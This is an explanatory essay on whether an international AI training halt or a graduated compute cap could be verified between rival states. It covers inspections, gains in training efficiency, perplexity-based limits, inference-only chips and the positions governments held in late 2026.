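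### Where AI differs

The missiles banned by the INF Treaty were not very valuable to the states that gave them up. The Los Angeles Times article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988) warned that they had little or no military significance, and that success with them might give people too much confidence in on-site inspection. A White House official noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) that the Soviet Union could also aim its permitted SS-25s at many of the banned SS-20s' targets. States might value advanced AI far more, and a country that stopped training would have no permitted substitute for a better model, except running its existing models on more chips.

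Some nuclear treaties also rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. As Daley points out, a lasting lead in AI might leave no such balance, so inspectors would need to find a larger share of the chips than of the missiles.

The biggest difference between missiles and AI models is what happens after a violation is discovered. If inspectors had found an SS-20 in a barn in 1992, Russia could have destroyed it in front of them and restored the ban. If inspectors found the chips behind a secret training run, they could remove the chips but, as with vials of bacteria, might not find every copy of the model. Daley writes that a system which discovers a run only after the model has been trained and copied gives its members information but no warning.

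## Does a halt stay verifiable as the years pass?

American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant had a fixed difference to check, because the banned missile's second stage was 20 centimetres shorter than the permitted one's. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have no such fixed measure. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a compute limit that catches dangerous runs in the first year may miss them by the fifth. Inspection tools should improve over the same period, so the rule that is easier to check at first may not remain so.

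### The first year

At first, inspectors would have to rely on declarations, switched-off chips and people on site. Perhaps a year later, they could also rely on slower links between racks. These measures suit a halt better than a cap, because training licensed under a cap needs fast links.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection as a way to start sooner. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already run the systems that collect this information, so nobody would have to invent new devices. With this access, inspectors could probably verify quite detailed rules, such as limits on post-training.

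If that is right, states could begin with licensed training and skip the halt. But each government would have to show its rival almost everything its companies know about building AI, and a halt is attractive because it avoids that exposure. Inspectors could also inspect only the companies they had been told about.

### Why some plans begin with a halt

AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for the United States begins with a pause because a pause requires the least from auditors. The group thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. It calls the pause a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume, and would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

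One of the later rules would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide which research was really about safety, since a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be helping its competitors too.

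Alternatively, a rule could allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The last rule needs the most judgement, because independent assessors would have to estimate the risk from each company's work. The company would have to stay below a limit, for instance a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

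In November, two members of the group worked out a version that doesn't need a pause first. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies could use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes models more capable. Because the rule limits a share of each company's compute, not the size of a training run, it is neither a halt nor a graduated cap. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Governments would use that year to set up something more durable, either Plan A or Plan S, for which the group points to the MIRI draft.

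In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) still wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. American auditors could verify the initial pause without waiting for a treaty.

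Plan A also begins with a halt, which Semafor, a news site, describes as a temporary pause in which the industry builds safeguards. Training then resumes under monitoring. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted, ten years earlier than under the plan.

The halt gives inspectors time to find chips and install equipment before they have to judge any licensed runs. The weak point comes when training resumes. Inspectors then have the harder job of judging licensed runs at declared sites, and any hidden cluster they missed is still there. Lawful models also start improving again, and *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this shortens a cheat's breakout time.

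### The same limit allows a better model each year

Training efficiency is the model performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. By most estimates, it improves about three- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold a year. At least one estimate is higher for developers catching up with an older model, probably because they can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs.

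Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the level that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today. Nobody knows the real level, but the example shows how quickly the numbers change. The table gives the figures after five years, including a slower rate of 1.5 times a year for comparison. It again assumes the chips run at half speed.

| Gain per year | Compute needed for the same model | H100s needed to train it in one year | What a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today |
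|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 8,400 | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 260 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

At the start, the run needs 64,000 H100s, which satellites would have a good chance of finding. If efficiency triples each year, it takes about 20 months for the number needed to fall below the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it takes about a year. This happens under both a halt and a cap, because a hidden cluster can do the same work whichever rule its owner is breaking.

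The two rules differ in how long their limits stay safe. In this example, a cap at 10^27 FLOP is exactly at the dangerous level, so it permits a dangerous run almost immediately, as soon as developers make any improvement. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times lower, so lawful developers would need about four to six years of progress to reach the dangerous level.

States could keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. A cap that began at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold each year would stand at 4.1 × 10^24 after five years, only about four times MIRI's current limit of 10^24. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of a few hundred chips. A halt lowered at the same rate would ban runs above 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in about three months. Enforcing that would mean monitoring individual computers. The authorities would probably do better to leave MIRI's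 limit unchanged for a few years and accept a smaller safety margin.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking both chips and chip-making equipment as thresholds fall. That would help with new chips, but existing chips matter more here. Barnett points out that if states can't track existing chips, better algorithms do more damage, because there are more unmonitored chips to run them on.

The five-year figures are extrapolations. They assume that past gains, made while many companies were running large experiments, will continue at the same rate and apply to models more capable than any that exist now.

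### Limiting the result instead of the compute

A limit on what a model can do wouldn't have to be lowered as training became more efficient. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If someone found a way to reach that score with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply.

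Pachocki himself noted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements made after pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the idea would help but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game the score. They give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly without being any less capable.

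A perplexity limit would also be harder to verify between rivals. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model, but to learn its perplexity they must run it or trust the developer's records. They can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists. Nobody knows a model's perplexity before training starts, either, which is the drawback that led MIRI to limit FLOP instead.

### Would a halt slow the gains?

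If efficiency improves mainly through large experiments, a halt would slow the gains that weaken its threshold. If the gain fell from 3 times a year to 1.5, the hidden run in the table would need 8,400 H100s after five years instead of 260. One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. That is a rough personal figure, but a large share is plausible, since many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

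Stopping the largest runs is not enough, because most of the work that improves the next model goes on between them. Lifland's group modelled a company that delayed a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continued, and dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times longer would be small.

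MIRI's limits would ban the larger experiments in this work but leave many smaller ones legal. A halt that allows inference would also let researchers keep using existing models to write code and look for better algorithms. The proposed remedy is to restrict which models may do this work. Lifland's group estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months.

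A cap would slow the gains less than a halt would, because lawful developers would keep running large experiments up to the ceiling. Their new models would also give followers something to copy. A worldwide halt would end that supply of new models, so the especially fast gains of developers who are catching up should shrink.

Other participants in the discussion of Plan A think compute limits alone could last a long time. One of them, who helped to produce the scenario, prefers a version that lets algorithms improve but heavily restricts the supply of chips. He guesses that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. That looks very optimistic if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, because the chips needed for a given model would fall more than 50,000-fold within a decade. His guess could be right only if scarce chips greatly slowed algorithmic research.

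### Can inspectors verify limits on research?

MIRI's draft restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A halt meant to last has to address algorithms and data too, or progress in them will cancel the limit on training scale.

In June 2026, researchers listed 28 candidate ways to verify restrictions on AI research, without taking a position on which research to prohibit. The list includes whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some aren't ready to use, and the researchers expect some to prove undesirable on closer inspection. The list is therefore a starting point for engineers and lawyers, and doesn't show that states could verify a research ban today.

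Whether a halt stays verifiable depends largely on how much computing power the forbidden research needs. Experiments on thousands of chips leave the same traces as training, so inspectors could use the same records and taps. Someone who works out a better algorithm on paper and tests it on a few chips leaves almost no trace for foreign inspectors to find, so states would depend on insiders to disclose that kind of work.

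Inspectors can check a plain halt at an inference site by measuring traffic and replaying some answers. To check a ban on certain research, they have to read code, notes and messages, as they would under Whole-Lab Inspection. A halt that relies on research limits to stay effective therefore loses much of its advantage in protecting secrets.

A reader of the Plan A announcement proposed going further by restricting what researchers may publish or teach, as governments have done for nuclear weapons and some radar technology. Chinese officials would be constantly present in American AI companies, and American officials in Chinese ones. The first person to reply objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant argued that if officials in both countries knew about a very efficient algorithm, either government could secretly run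 it on a modest number of chips, and the other couldn't tell. The reader conceded that this would be very bad and said the main benefit of the restrictions was delay.

Plan A instead calls for publishing algorithms. Everyone then knows what a hidden cluster could do, but its operators get every improvement without doing the research themselves.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

States could also change which chips are made. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train new AI models, and owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones came into use. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the paper's authors, summarised the plan in an article in Mint. They think such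 a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says that an inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training needs. Designers could also make it run only approved models. The most extreme version builds one model's parameters into the circuits so nobody can change them.

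Chips of this kind already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports that the company Taalas built a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 into a chip, and that the chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August. Few customers want such a chip while better models keep appearing, because it soon goes out of date. During a halt, the best models would stay the same for years, so the chips would become more attractive. But because their parameters are fixed, the chips can't be updated if someone finds a dangerous fault in the model.

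This would make verification much easier. Once owners had given up the old chips, a training-capable chip outside a declared site would be a violation in itself, which an inspector could recognise by examining the hardware. As in a full shutdown, inspectors would only need to check whether prohibited chips existed, but states could still use their AI systems. A cap can't work this way, because licensed developers need training-capable chips and factories must keep making them. Each year's production would add to the stock from which somebody could divert a few thousand.

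The plan allows a small exception. States could set up internationally governed sites where researchers use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work, much as the chemical weapons treaty lets a country keep a small amount of sarin.

The line between the two kinds of chip is somewhat blurred. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a way to adapt a language model on a phone. The phone's AI processor handles the large, fixed part of the model, while the main processor updates a small set of added parameters. This is far from training a leading model, and a chip that accepts only approved models might block it. But it counts as training under MIRI's definition, and it shows that a processor can help with training without changing any parameters itself.

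### How long would the old chips matter?

Verification is harder in the years before the old chips are gone. Fithian says in the interview that tools for verifying that training-capable chips aren't being used for training are still in development. He is less worried about finding the chips, because they are expensive and leave records. An American business that buys $10 million of computers will normally report the purchase to the tax authorities to get a large deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but a government that wanted to hide chips wouldn't claim a deduction.

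His other argument is about scale. He estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he thinks nobody could easily do that while pretending to use the chips for something else. But the number of chips needed falls as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the same model would need about 400 of those chips after five years, or 13 if efficiency grew sixfold each year.

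A cheater would want a model much better than Astra, and training one would take more chips. Suppose it takes 300,000 today. For the same run to still need at least 10,000 chips in ten years, efficiency could improve by only about 1.4 times a year, less than half the rate at the bottom of the current range. The pause could therefore last a decade only if it slowed research sharply or if very few old chips were left.

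Waiting for hidden chips to break wouldn't be enough. If they last about five years, a hidden stock loses roughly a fifth of its chips each year, while the number needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds when efficiency triples. Inspectors would have to find most of the chips early. The Mint article warns that a pause might not last without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips. It also warns that governments may lack patience, and that the companies whose models are approved could become privileged monopolists.

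### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has adopted a training halt or a graduated cap of the kind these plans describe. Nautilus reported in November that the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a further exchange due by November. They also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither step limits training.

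A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of additional AI computing power and related exports, without directly banning training. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from August, argues that treaties of this kind don't work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have acquired them in the more than fifty years since, fewer than many governments once feared. The comparison is still worrying because AI training, unlike building a bomb, has become several times cheaper every year.

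The companies mostly want something milder than a halt. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he prefers checkpoints, where a developer would have to show that a more capable model was safe before continuing. He also wants agreements with countries such as China that address the risk of secret noncompliance. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

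More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down AI development. Those tools would help with both a halt and a cap. The hardwired pause proposal is based on the assumption that each government would stop only if it could verify that the other had stopped too, and Fithian expects the verification tools to take some time to build. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, but says it could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.
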